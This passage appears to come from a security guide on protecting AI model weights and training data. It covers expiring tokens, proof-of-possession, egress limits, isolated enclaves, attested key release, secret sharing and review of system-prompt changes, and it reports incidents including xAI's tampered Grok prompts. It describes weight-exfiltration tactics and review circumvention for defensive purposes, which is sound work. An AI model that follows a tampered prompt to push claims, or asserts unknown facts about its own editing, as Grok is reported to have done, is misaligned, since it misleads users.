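4. The tool attaches the signed record to each request.
5. The storage service checks the signature with the issuer's public key, then compares the record with the request and the current time.

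The signed record might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "access-issuer",
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "aud": "weight-storage",
  "scope": "read:checkpoint-41 write:test-cluster",
  "iat": 1796224200,
  "exp": 1796227800
}
```

The last two numbers are 15:10 and 16:10 on 2 December. If the engineer doesn't collect the token until 15:50, it should last only 20 minutes, because a full hour would outlast the colleague's approval.

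The storage service can check the token without contacting the issuer. This is fast even when thousands of machines read data at once, but it also means the service won't detect the change if someone cancels the grant at 15:20.

Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer for AI research, works in a similar way. It issues certificates for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. A program on the researcher's laptop sends a public key and opens a login page. After the researcher logs in, a project database confirms that they have access and lists their accounts. The issuer then signs the public key together with those account names and an expiry time.

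A certificate can also carry restrictions. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, includes one that limits the holder to a single command and another that limits the network addresses they may connect from. A server must reject a certificate that contains a restriction it doesn't recognise, so outdated software can't ignore these limits.

### Cloud sessions, SSH certificates and workload identities

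In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a person or program takes on a role, a named set of permissions, and receives temporary credentials for it. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs, or "workloads", and SPIRE is software that issues these identities.

| | AWS role session | SSH certificate | SPIFFE identity from SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the issuer provides | Temporary keys for a role | A signed public key with account names | A certificate or token that names a program |
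| Typical life | 1 hour by default, 15 minutes to 12 hours | A few hours to a working day | 1 hour for a certificate, 5 minutes for a token |
| Who can cut it off early | An administrator of the role | Administrators of each server | The issuer's administrators can stop renewal |

Some credentials can last much longer. AWS also offers session credentials that last up to 36 hours, and the SSH format allows certificates with no end date. An SSH server checks a certificate's dates when someone logs in, so an open connection can outlast the certificate. Teleport, which sells access software, recommends certificates that last for one session but considers a working day acceptable. Teleport reports that Uber sets certificate lifespans according to an employee's role.

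Early cancellation is more complicated than the table suggests. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says issued credentials "cannot be revoked", while its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to revoke them. Both are right in a sense. The credentials stay valid until they expire, but an administrator can make them useless by removing their permissions, which AWS checks on every request. The change may take a few minutes to take effect.

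An administrator can block a single session or all sessions that use a role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a method that blocks every session started before the revocation, including those of legitimate users. It doesn't block later sessions, so an intruder who can still log in can assume the role again. Administrators need to close the compromised account as well. Giving each job its own role would let them stop one job without interrupting the others.

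The SSH certificate format has no revocation mechanism. Miller recommends that servers keep a list of certificates to reject, but a company with thousands of servers then has to send every update to all of them. Short lifetimes make revocation less important, since a stolen certificate that lasts an hour will often expire before anyone notices the theft.

### When someone copies the token

If malicious software copies the engineer's token at 15:15, the thief can use it from another computer until 16:10. That is more than enough time to copy the checkpoint if the network lets the data out. The engineer's security key doesn't prevent this, because the login is already over and the storage service checks only the token.

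A token that works for whoever holds it is a bearer token. It can leak through a log file, a browser extension or a flaw in the software that handles it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to make the copied token useless by itself:

- The copying tool generates a private key and a public key.
- The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
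- For each request, the tool signs a small proof containing the request's address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
- The storage service checks that the proof matches the request and that its key matches the fingerprint.

A thief who has only the token can't sign new proofs. But malicious software on the engineer's laptop can use the private key there, even if the hardware prevents copying. The software can also sign proofs with future timestamps and send them to another computer along with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work and uses them elsewhere later, outside the bank's audit controls.

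A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value the service recently issued. The standard makes this optional, but weight storage should require it. Without it, the prepared proofs work for as long as the token does.

The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request or any text after a question mark in the address. If the checkpoint's number is in the body, the service relies on the encrypted connection to stop anyone from changing it. Putting the number in the main part of the address avoids this problem because the proof covers that part.

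Ordinarily, only the server proves its identity when an encrypted connection opens. With mutual TLS, the client also proves that it holds a particular private key, and the service accepts the token only on a connection made with that key. This protects the whole request in transit and prevents a thief from preparing proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues note that mutual TLS works poorly in web browsers, so it suits copying programs and training jobs better than web pages. It also doesn't stop malicious software that can open its own connection from the right machine.

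Public statistics on the use of either method are hard to find. Bearer tokens were standard for most of OAuth's history, according to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools, which found that only 8.5% used OAuth. DPoP extends OAuth, so at most 8.5% of these servers could have been using it. Most of these servers are small public projects, though, and AI developers may protect their weight storage better.

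### Ending a session before it expires

If the security team discovers the theft at 15:20, the token stays valid for another 50 minutes. A revocation signal is a message telling services to end a session immediately. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines a common format for these messages.

Without such a signal, closing an account may not end its sessions. AWS gives the example of an employee who leaves a company during a long cloud session. The company can remove the employee from its login system, but credentials already issued for an AWS role stay valid for the rest of the session, which could be up to 12 hours.

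Isambard-AI has a "kill switch" at the gateway that all SSH connections pass through. Staff outside the supercomputer team can use it to cut off one user immediately, or to shut the gateway and block everyone. The switch also ends open connections, which an expired certificate might not do.

All of these methods depend on a person or system noticing the theft. Since copying a checkpoint can take as little as 13 minutes, a signal sent after 15 minutes may arrive too late. Any service that misses the signal will also keep accepting the token until it expires. As with DPoP, there is little public data on how many services act on these signals. AWS's method for denying permissions is available to all its customers, but that doesn't show how many have practised using it.

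### A 60-day job on 15-minute tokens

An hour is enough to copy a checkpoint, but a large training run can last months. A 60-day run that uses 15-minute tokens needs 60 × 24 × 4 = 5,760 renewals, and nobody will touch a security key for each one. The job's service account therefore needs permission to renew its own access, which is a standing privilege for 60 days.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines zero standing privilege as a rule that machine identities never hold a credential or access right at rest. The training job does not meet that definition, however quickly its tokens expire. An intruder who controls the training machine can collect each new token as it arrives.

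Short-lived tokens still have two benefits. A token that leaks into a log file stops working within 15 minutes. Staff can also end the job's access by refusing to renew its token, without sending a message to every storage server.

The renewal permission can be narrow too. The company could limit it to:

- the approved length of the run, plus a few days for delays;
- the machines assigned to the run;
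- the run's own dataset and checkpoint folder;
- times when the scheduling system shows that the job is running approved code.

The issuer can check all of these at each renewal. *PKI at Scale Using Short-lived Certificates*, Payne's talk about experience with such systems, lists deciding whether a machine is trustworthy enough to receive new credentials as an operational challenge. If a check fails, someone has to decide whether to stop an expensive run or risk leaving an intruder with access. A sensible default is to pause the job after it saves its progress, since staff can resume a paused run but can't recover stolen weights.

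The renewals also make the job dependent on the issuer. If each renewal had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and could not be retried, the run would have a 44% chance of losing access at least once. Encryption Consulting warns that when SPIRE is unavailable, authentication fails in every program that depends on it.

Renewing each 15-minute token halfway through its life doubles the number of renewals to 11,520 but leaves 7.5 minutes to retry if a renewal fails. Renewing one-hour tokens halfway leaves 30 minutes, though a thief could use a stolen token for up to an hour. That risk may be acceptable for reading ordinary training data, but access to model weights should have the shorter limit and a reliable backup issuer.

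An issuer can handle the volume of renewal requests. If 10,000 machines each renew every 15 minutes, it receives about 11 requests a second. By default, SPIRE allows 500 signing requests a second from a single network address, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

### How a new job proves its identity

The job needs an initial credential before it can renew one. The issuer requires proof of identity, but a job that has just started has none. A password saved in the job's settings would solve this, but it would be the kind of long-lived secret the company wants to remove.

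*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "bootstrap paradox" and recommends separating a program's starting identity from its permission to act. The starting identity shows only which program is asking. The issuer grants permission after checking the user, the policy and the request. The review is about AI agents, but the same separation works for training jobs.

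The starting identity can come from attestation, which is evidence from the hardware or platform about which machine and program made the request. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two stages of attestation.

SPIRE first identifies the machine. In a cloud, a SPIRE program on the machine gets an identity document from the cloud provider and sends it to the SPIRE server, which can confirm it with the provider. In a company's own data centre, the machine can prove that it holds a private key stored in a security chip. If neither method is available, an administrator can install the program with a single-use code that expires after ten minutes by default.

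SPIRE then identifies the job. When the job requests an identity, the SPIRE program on the machine uses the operating system to find which process made the request. It may check the process's user account, file location or account in the company's job-management software. If these match an entry that administrators have registered, SPIRE gives the job its identity.

No one has to put a password in the job's settings, but the company has to trust the cloud provider or security chip, the operating system and the people who register jobs. An intruder who controls the operating system could make another program look like the training job. If the registration lists only a user account and a file location, someone who replaces the file at that location would get the job's identity. Registrations for jobs that can read weights should need a second person's approval, like other changes to access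 rules.

### Why the signing key matters most

Someone who steals the issuer's private key can write a token for any checkpoint, in any engineer's name, with any expiry date. The storage service will accept it because the signature is genuine. The thief doesn't need a fresh login, a colleague's approval or an attested machine, and the issuer's log will have no record of the token. Miller warns that a stolen SSH issuing key lets an attacker create certificates that every system trusting the issuer will accept.

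A hardware security module can make the private key harder to steal because it signs credentials without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the issuer can still use the module to sign false credentials, but only until staff regain control. Any credentials signed before then keep working until they expire, and the intruder may have set an expiry date ten years away. The storage service can limit the damage by rejecting any credential with a stated lifetime of more than an hour.

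Miller also suggests keeping the key offline except when the issuer needs it. That could work for a key used a few times a year, but not for one that signs thousands of renewals. A company can instead have a heavily protected main key certify a working key, which the issuer uses for everyday credentials.

SPIRE supports this arrangement, and its working keys last 24 hours by default. It can store them in a cloud key service, in separate secret-management software, in memory or on disk. A key on disk is easy to copy. A key in memory disappears when the server restarts, but an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to read it.

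Replacing a key daily limits how long a stolen copy works. It does nothing if the intruder can steal the next key too, or if services never stop trusting old ones. If credentials last an hour, services need to keep trusting the old public key for an hour after the issuer stops using it.

The storage service for model weights could accept credentials only from its own issuer, so that a key stolen from the issuer for ordinary office systems wouldn't give access to weights. The company could also check the credentials the service accepts against the issuer's records, because a credential missing from those records is probably forged. If the issuer is SPIRE, administrators would first have to turn on its audit log, which is off by default.

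### Many leaked keys still work

A company that issues one-hour tokens may still have old, non-expiring keys in its code and settings. In *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched September 2025 data from about ten million websites for exposed keys. They tested keys for 14 services by sending harmless requests and found 1,748 that worked, including 283 for AWS and 181 for OpenAI.

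The working keys had been public for an average of 12 months. If they had been one-hour tokens, nearly all would have expired before anyone found them. Most of the exposed keys were in JavaScript files, often bundles generated for the live site, so scanning the original code could miss them. Demir and colleagues consider their total a minimum because they tested only 14 services and their scanner could miss keys in unusual formats.

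| Where the keys were | Found | Still worked |
|---|---|---|
| AWS keys on websites | 1,515 | 283 (19%) |
| OpenAI keys on websites | 1,037 | 181 (17%) |
| Keys in public MCP settings files | 24,008 | 2,117 (9%) |

The last row comes from a survey of GitHub, a code-sharing site, cited in *Agent Authenticator*. The survey found 28.65 million newly leaked passwords, keys and other secrets in 2025, and leaks of keys for AI services rose by 81%. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 23.8 million for 2024, and warns that such totals depend on what a scanner counts as a secret. The totals also include secrets that may never have worked, so the number of working keys is better evidence of risk.

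Of the MCP servers analyzed, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. This is the most direct of these measures of how common long-lived credentials are, but it covers public tools for AI models, not the systems where developers store weights. Anthropic hasn't published how many of its accounts still have standing access.

Keys can also leak from a platform that stores them for many customers. In June 2024, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with their hosted applications, and advised those affected to replace them. Replacing a fixed key depends on its owner reading the warning and acting on it. When Demir and colleagues notified the owners of the exposed keys they had found, about half of the keys were gone within two weeks.

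## Limits on copying weights and training data after approval

A one-hour token doesn't limit how much data leaves during that hour, and copying checkpoint 41 takes only about 13 minutes on a fast network. To limit the loss, a company has to slow outbound transfers or make copies unusable elsewhere.

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter is a 16-bit number. That is twice the size of the one-terabyte checkpoint in the earlier example. The copying time is:

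time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ network speed

Copying the weights of a model with 10¹² parameters, stored at 16 bits each, over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 10¹² × 16 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A two-hour access grant is long enough to copy them more than four times.

*Own calculation for a trillion-parameter model, assuming the copy uses the link's full speed.*

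| Outbound speed | 16 bits per parameter (2 TB) | 4 bits per parameter (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Developers often round weights to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality. An intruder who can run programs on a machine with access to the weights can do the same before sending them, which cuts the transfer time to a quarter. A thief can also leave out the extra numbers that a checkpoint may contain for resuming training. A company should therefore base its limits on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing.

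### Egress limits

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time. Unlike a login check, it also restricts a dishonest engineer whose identity and grant are genuine. It doesn't make theft impossible, but it gives security staff time to notice. If they expect to find an intruder within 30 days, a 4-bit copy should take at least that long:

4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 megabits per second

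In a May 2025 announcement, Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. It expected rates to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they presumably weren't that low yet. Anthropic said the limits were already useful because security systems could block traffic when bandwidth use looked unusual, and because setting the limits had forced the company to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

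By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called its egress limits "preliminary". It said that they made large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still listed the limits among the company's controls. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that it had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. With such a block, data can leave only through permitted connections, and egress limits cap how fast it can do so. Anthropic hasn't published its rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying the weights would take.

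A limit has to apply to the combined traffic crossing the boundary. If each of a hundred machines may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send out the 2-terabyte model in less than four and a half hours. An intruder might also avoid the company's network by having a cloud provider copy files from one storage account to another. Anthropic has a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter.

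The same weights may also be stored in several companies' data centres. Anthropic offers its models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In 2025, it required partners to have equivalent security controls. It named several, including audit logs and approval of access, but did not mention egress limits, though the list may have been incomplete. A strict egress limit at one site gives little protection if another site stores the same model and has a fast outbound connection. Anthropic reportedly expects this problem to grow as it adds capacity from providers with uneven security.

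### How low can the limit go?

The limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic. If a popular service generates a million tokens a second and each takes four bytes to send, its answers need 32 megabits per second. That is enough to copy out the 2-terabyte model in under six days and the 4-bit version in about a day and a half.

The company can reduce the traffic by removing hidden reasoning, which users never see, before the answers cross the boundary. If that reasoning makes up four-fifths of the tokens, removing it cuts the required rate to 6.4 megabits per second, and the two copies would then take 29 days and one week, respectively. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this method in their draft standard for security level 5, along with combining results inside the boundary and sending out only what people need. They acknowledge that an egress limit works only if a model is much larger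 than the outputs that have to leave.

An intruder who used the full rate allowed by the limit during busy hours would crowd out customers' answers, and someone would notice. But a limit high enough for the daytime peak leaves spare capacity that an intruder could use at night. A company could lower the limit at quiet times or compare the outgoing bytes with its record of answers sent.

Legitimate exports also need a faster route, because a 2-terabyte model would take about four months to send at 1.5 megabits per second. One solution is to open such a route to a single destination, with a fixed allowance of bytes. For checkpoint 41, the allowance would be one terabyte to the testing cluster, after which the route closes. A second copy would fail, as would a larger checkpoint sent by mistake. The allowance still lets one complete copy through, so this safeguard depends on the colleague's approval.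 Raising a limit or opening a route should require two people, for the same reason that a weight export does.

### Weight enclaves

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than a limit set in software. Its weight enclaves, which run only tested and signed code, sit inside a larger network with no outside connections. They are for work that needs the weights themselves, such as training, inference and studying a model's internals. Three more rules apply:

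- Nobody may write and run code interactively.
- Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave.
- Transfers above the cap travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, could loosen a software limit. A hardware cap still restricts how much is lost, even if the intruder controls the software and nobody detects the theft. The draft leaves companies to calculate the maximum rate from the size of their models and the attackers they expect, and lists suitable thresholds among its open questions.

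The ban on interactive coding prevents an engineer from using a command prompt to write a short program that reads the weights and sends them elsewhere. It would slow researchers who investigate a model by trial and error, because they would have to get every new script tested and signed. Researchers who only need a model's answers can still write and test programs in the larger network, where the draft also allows AI models to run their own experiments in confined environments.

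Each enclave must fit in a single facility and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. This could be a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites. The sites normally exchange gradients, the corrections to the weights that each site calculates from its share of the data. If they exchanged 2 terabytes every ten seconds, they would need 1.6 terabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, one exchange would take 18.5 days. Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often would help, but the first rate is 160,000 times the second.

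Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under this rule, or may need very different methods. In their one speculative example, sites doing reinforcement learning (training a model on its own attempts at tasks) exchange gradients once a day on physical media, which is 8,640 times less often than every ten seconds. They also ask for evidence on whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance link safe enough, which they say could change the requirement. Sending a disk of weights by courier is also a weight export, so it should need two approvals, and the decryption key shouldn't travel with the disk.

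There is little public experience with this kind of isolation. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments without outside connections, mainly to measure how much they slow people down. It hasn't published the size of the slowdown, and it had given less attention to the physical security that would need to match. It planned to move some inference into isolated environments "in the near future". Inference is a sensible place to start, since it mostly needs prompts to come in and answers to go out.

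In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI was sceptical of the word "airgap", which usually means a complete lack of outside connections, because staff need access to manage the computers. The company preferred to isolate sensitive workloads from the internet and other untrusted networks, and to design the management connections carefully.

### Decryption keys for approved hardware

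Encryption can protect the weights even if a copy leaks. The files stay encrypted in storage, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only to hardware that passes a check. OpenAI described in 2024 how weights could stay encrypted until an AI accelerator, a chip that trains or runs models, loads them. A company could also encrypt weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them.

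With the accelerator features that Thiergart and colleagues call for, a release of checkpoint 41's key might go as follows:

1. Each accelerator starts up and records hashes of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It also has an identity key from the factory.
2. The key service sends the accelerator a random challenge, as in a login.
3. The accelerator creates a temporary key pair. It uses its identity key to sign an attestation containing the challenge, the hashes and the temporary public key.
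4. The key service checks the signature, compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware, and confirms that the job has a current grant for checkpoint 41.
5. The key service encrypts the checkpoint's key with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. The accelerator shuts the host, the ordinary computer it is attached to, out of its protected memory. It then decrypts the key and the weights.
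7. The accelerator encrypts any data that goes back through the host before giving it access to that memory again.

The host handles only encrypted weights, so an intruder with full control of it can copy the files but not read them. An engineer who takes the encrypted files home can't use them either, because a home computer can't produce an acceptable attestation.

Cancelling the grant prevents the next key release but does not affect an accelerator that already holds the key, so staff also have to stop the job. If each checkpoint has its own key, one mistaken release exposes only one checkpoint.

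Attestation identifies the hardware and its firmware, but it doesn't establish that a job does only what it should. An approved accelerator will run approved code even if that code writes the weights into its output. The draft therefore requires accelerators to check a signature on all the code they run, but warns that signatures aren't enough. An intruder who controls the host might leak data by combining permitted operations, such as one that copies a block of memory and another that sends a block of memory to a user as an answer.

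The draft suggests two remedies for such combinations. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or the company could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that they don't leak, alone or together. It is an open question whether either method will work for ordinary training and research.

### What current accelerators can't do

Current accelerators don't yet meet all of the draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could undermine the accelerator's protection. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks, such as someone opening the machine and tampering with the chip. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't rely on the main processor, but a company can't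 add such features to chips it already owns, and new hardware protections take years to develop.

OpenAI made a similar assessment in 2024, when the first accelerators with encrypted processing were just reaching the market. It called the technology "nascent" and expected flaws, since researchers had found vulnerabilities in the equivalent features in ordinary processors.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have adopted the technology throughout model development. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, a feasibility study for doing so was one of several candidate projects in February 2026, but neither of the two projects Anthropic described in April was that study. Using the technology for a finished model that only answers questions should be easier, because the code changes less often than in research.

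### Splitting a key among custodians

Attested release suits jobs that start automatically at any hour. For a rare operation such as a weight export, a company can also divide the decryption key among several people. Shamir's Secret Sharing splits a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. OpenAI mentions this method as a way to protect the master keys behind website certificates.

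If any two of three custodians should be able to rebuild the key, the method relies on the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 4, and gives each custodian one point on the line y = 7 + 4x:

- The first custodian gets (1, 11).
- The second gets (2, 15).
- The third gets (3, 19).

The first two custodians can calculate the slope as 15 − 11 = 4 and then the key as 11 − 4 = 7. With only one point, every key is still possible, because each gives a different line through that point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime, so a single share gives no hint of the key. To require three custodians, the company uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

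This is stronger than an approval in a database, because an intruder who controls the approval service could add a false approval but couldn't calculate a missing share. The draft standard accepts either method for two-party control.

Choosing how many shares to require involves the same trade-off as choosing approvers. The table reuses the earlier assumptions that an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over each custodian's account in a year, and that each custodian can respond promptly half the time.

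*Own calculation with illustrative figures, assuming that custodians' accounts and schedules are independent and that controlling an account gives the intruder the share.*

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that an intruder gets enough | Chance that enough custodians can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 50% |

Two or three shares would be reasonable for a weekly export that staff can schedule, but even the 81% would be far too low for servers that restart all day. OpenAI makes the related point that weights, unlike master keys, can't stay offline permanently, because they have to be online for anyone to use them.

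The key is most exposed when the custodians combine their shares, because the machine that combines them briefly holds the whole key and could keep a copy. Combining them inside a hardware security module is safer, since the module can decrypt the checkpoint's key for one approved accelerator without revealing anything to the custodians. If three of the five custodians lose their shares under a three-share rule, the key is lost, and so are the weights unless the company has another copy.

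### Training data is harder to confine

Weights can stay on a few machines while thousands of people use the model. Training data is harder to confine because researchers have to look at it and many jobs have to read all of it. Size also protects some training data less than it protects weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying out 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each (60 terabytes) would take about a year and a half, but copying out a million specialist-written examples at 5 kilobytes each (5 gigabytes) would take only 67 minutes. These sizes are illustrative, but an egress limit that delays the theft of a model for weeks may delay the theft of the most valuable training data by only an hour.

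The company therefore has to control how people and jobs read the data. It can grant access to a whole dataset, answer one query at a time, or provide a controlled workspace, which is a remote computer where people can work with data but can't download it.

*Own analysis.*

| | Whole dataset | One query at a time | Controlled workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | The files | Totals or a few records | A remote session next to the data |
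| Possible loss from a stolen session | The whole dataset | As much as the query cap allows | What the thief can see, plus what gets through the exit |
| Main cost | Few obstacles to copying | Building a query service that can answer unusual questions | Slower work, and reviewing what leaves |
| Best suited to | Training jobs | Viewing samples and counting | Cleaning data and finding faults |

A training job usually needs every record, so approving its queries one by one would not limit what it reads. It is better to let the job's service account read one named dataset and to block the job's outbound traffic, as Anthropic now does by default on its clusters. Giving a person the same read access is riskier because the files may end up on their laptop.

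The service can also answer queries about the training data one at a time. A researcher might ask for 300 random records in French, or for the number of duplicates. The daily cap on sampling applies to these queries, and the service should also keep a count for each person over several weeks. Totals can leak information too. If someone asks how many of 20 patients have a certain illness and then asks about 19 of them, the difference reveals whether the last patient has it. The service can refuse questions about small groups, but it also has to look for pairs of large groups that differ by only a few people.

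A controlled workspace lets researchers write code, which the draft standard forbids next to the weights. Writing code is less risky here if the workspace contains no weights and only the data the task requires. Charts and summaries can leave through a monitored exit with a size limit. A determined person can still photograph the screen or hide records in a chart. Copying a billion records this way is impractical, but stealing fifty medical records is easy, so very private data may need names removed before anyone opens it.

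### Approving exports instead of daily reading

If 200 researchers each open training data ten times a day and each approval takes two minutes, approvers would spend about 67 hours a day on 2,000 requests. They would also learn very little from them, because a request to "view 300 records to investigate odd answers" looks the same whether or not the researcher is honest.

An approver has much more to judge in an export request than in a request for daily reading, because an export request includes a dataset, a destination and a size. There might also be only three a week. If a team requests 5 terabytes to find examples for a presentation, the approver can see the mismatch. An organization can therefore control daily reading with narrow permissions, query caps and workspaces, and reserve one-off grants for bulk export. These controls cover only reading and copying, since changes to a dataset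 need a different kind of review.

### Misuse at data-labelling vendors

Developers also depend on outside vendors whose workers write examples and rate models' answers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, roughly 50,000 people at such vendors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. That is around 400,000 a day, too many to approve individually. Only the vendors had vetted these workers.

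In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a service. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it.

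The contractors misused models but didn't take any weights or customer data, and no training data is known to have leaked. The incident is still a warning for platforms that collect such data. The key gave access to more than the contractors' work required, and the access lasted for weeks because Anthropic didn't know about it. If a similar key had opened a data store limited to 10 megabits per second, someone could have copied 1.5 terabytes in two weeks, or 300 times the size of the specialists' examples.

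A key with narrower access would have reduced the damage more than a faster response, since the 90-minute response was already quick. For vendors that work with existing training data, a developer can provide a controlled workspace or send one small batch at a time. Once a vendor has its own copy of a dataset, the developer's query caps and egress limits no longer apply to that copy.

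## Approving changes to production configuration and training data

Egress limits and encrypted weights don't prevent someone from rewriting a line in a system prompt, because the change sends almost nothing out of the company's network. Expiring permission also helps less with edits than with reads. A one-hour grant stops an engineer from reading a dataset once the hour ends, but a system prompt edited during that hour continues to affect every answer until someone replaces it.

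It is safer for a colleague to approve the exact text of a change to the assistant's prompt than to approve an hour of edit access, which allows any text the engineer might type. A release program then installs the approved version, so the engineer doesn't need permission to edit the live prompt.

### A prompt edit from proposal to rollback

Suppose a company's assistant has the instruction "Do not discuss medicine doses", and users complain that it won't quote the leaflet that comes with a medicine. An engineer wants to change the instruction to "Discuss medicine doses only by quoting the official leaflet."

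1. The engineer edits a copy of the prompt in the company's code repository and writes down the reason.
2. The engineer saves the edit as a signed commit. A commit is a recorded change with a hash that depends on the exact contents of the files, and the signature shows whose private key signed it.
3. Test software puts saved questions to the assistant with the old prompt and the new one, and compares the answers.
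4. A second reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side, along with the test results, and approves the commit.
5. The release program installs the new prompt for 1% of conversations.
6. If complaints and automated measurements look normal, the program extends the new prompt to everyone.
7. If they don't, an engineer on duty restores the previous version.

The approval from step 4 might look like this:

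```
{
  "commit": "9f2c61d0...",
  "prompt_sha256": "b81e07aa...",
  "author": "engineer-17",
  "approver": "engineer-32",
  "target": "assistant-production",
  "expires": "2026-12-03T17:00:00Z"
}
```

If the engineer adds one word after the approval, the hash changes and the release program finds no approval for the new text. A review system that carried approvals over to later edits would let someone get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful line.

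The servers that run the assistant should make the same comparison whenever they load a prompt. If they load whatever text is in a settings database, an administrator can skip the review by editing the database, and the repository will still show the approved version.

The small release in step 5 limits the damage from mistakes that the tests and the reviewer missed. If the service handles a million conversations a day, about 417 an hour get the new prompt. If the prompt spoils one conversation in 1,000, there is a 34% chance of at least one bad answer in the first hour, and near certainty over a full day. Someone still has to recognise the bad answer. A small release is therefore a good way to catch a change that disrupts everything, but it could easily miss one that affects a rare topic.

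Rollback should need only one person with a fresh login, because the previous version was already approved. The release program should limit this shortcut to recent versions, since an instruction that worked with last year's model may cause problems with the current one.

### Where the fresh login belongs

Engineers make commits all day, so if each one required a login prompt, they would soon approve it out of habit. The key that signs commits may also be stored on the engineer's laptop, where malicious software can use it. A step-up check works better at the approval in step 4 and the start of the release in step 5, which happen only a few times a week for a production prompt. As with a weight export, the login challenge can include the operation, identified here by the commit's hash.

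Code review checks the change itself, and the fresh login confirms who is approving it. An intruder who has hijacked two engineers' sessions could propose a prompt from one account and approve it from the other within a minute. Requiring the second engineer to touch their security key blocks this attack. It does not stop a genuine employee from making a bad change, as happened in xAI's first prompt incident in 2025.

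### Grok in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

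Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because xAI left its prompts open for users to see. That openness helped users discover the change, but only after it was already affecting answers. One employee had been able to make the change alone.

In the second incident, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, according to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

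By then xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but it said the process "was circumvented". The company didn't name the person who made the change, publish the exact text or explain how it got past review. The person might have used an administrator's override, edited the live settings directly or taken over a colleague's account, and each would need a different remedy. A Grok reply to a user attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its prompt.

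xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### Did xAI's promises work?

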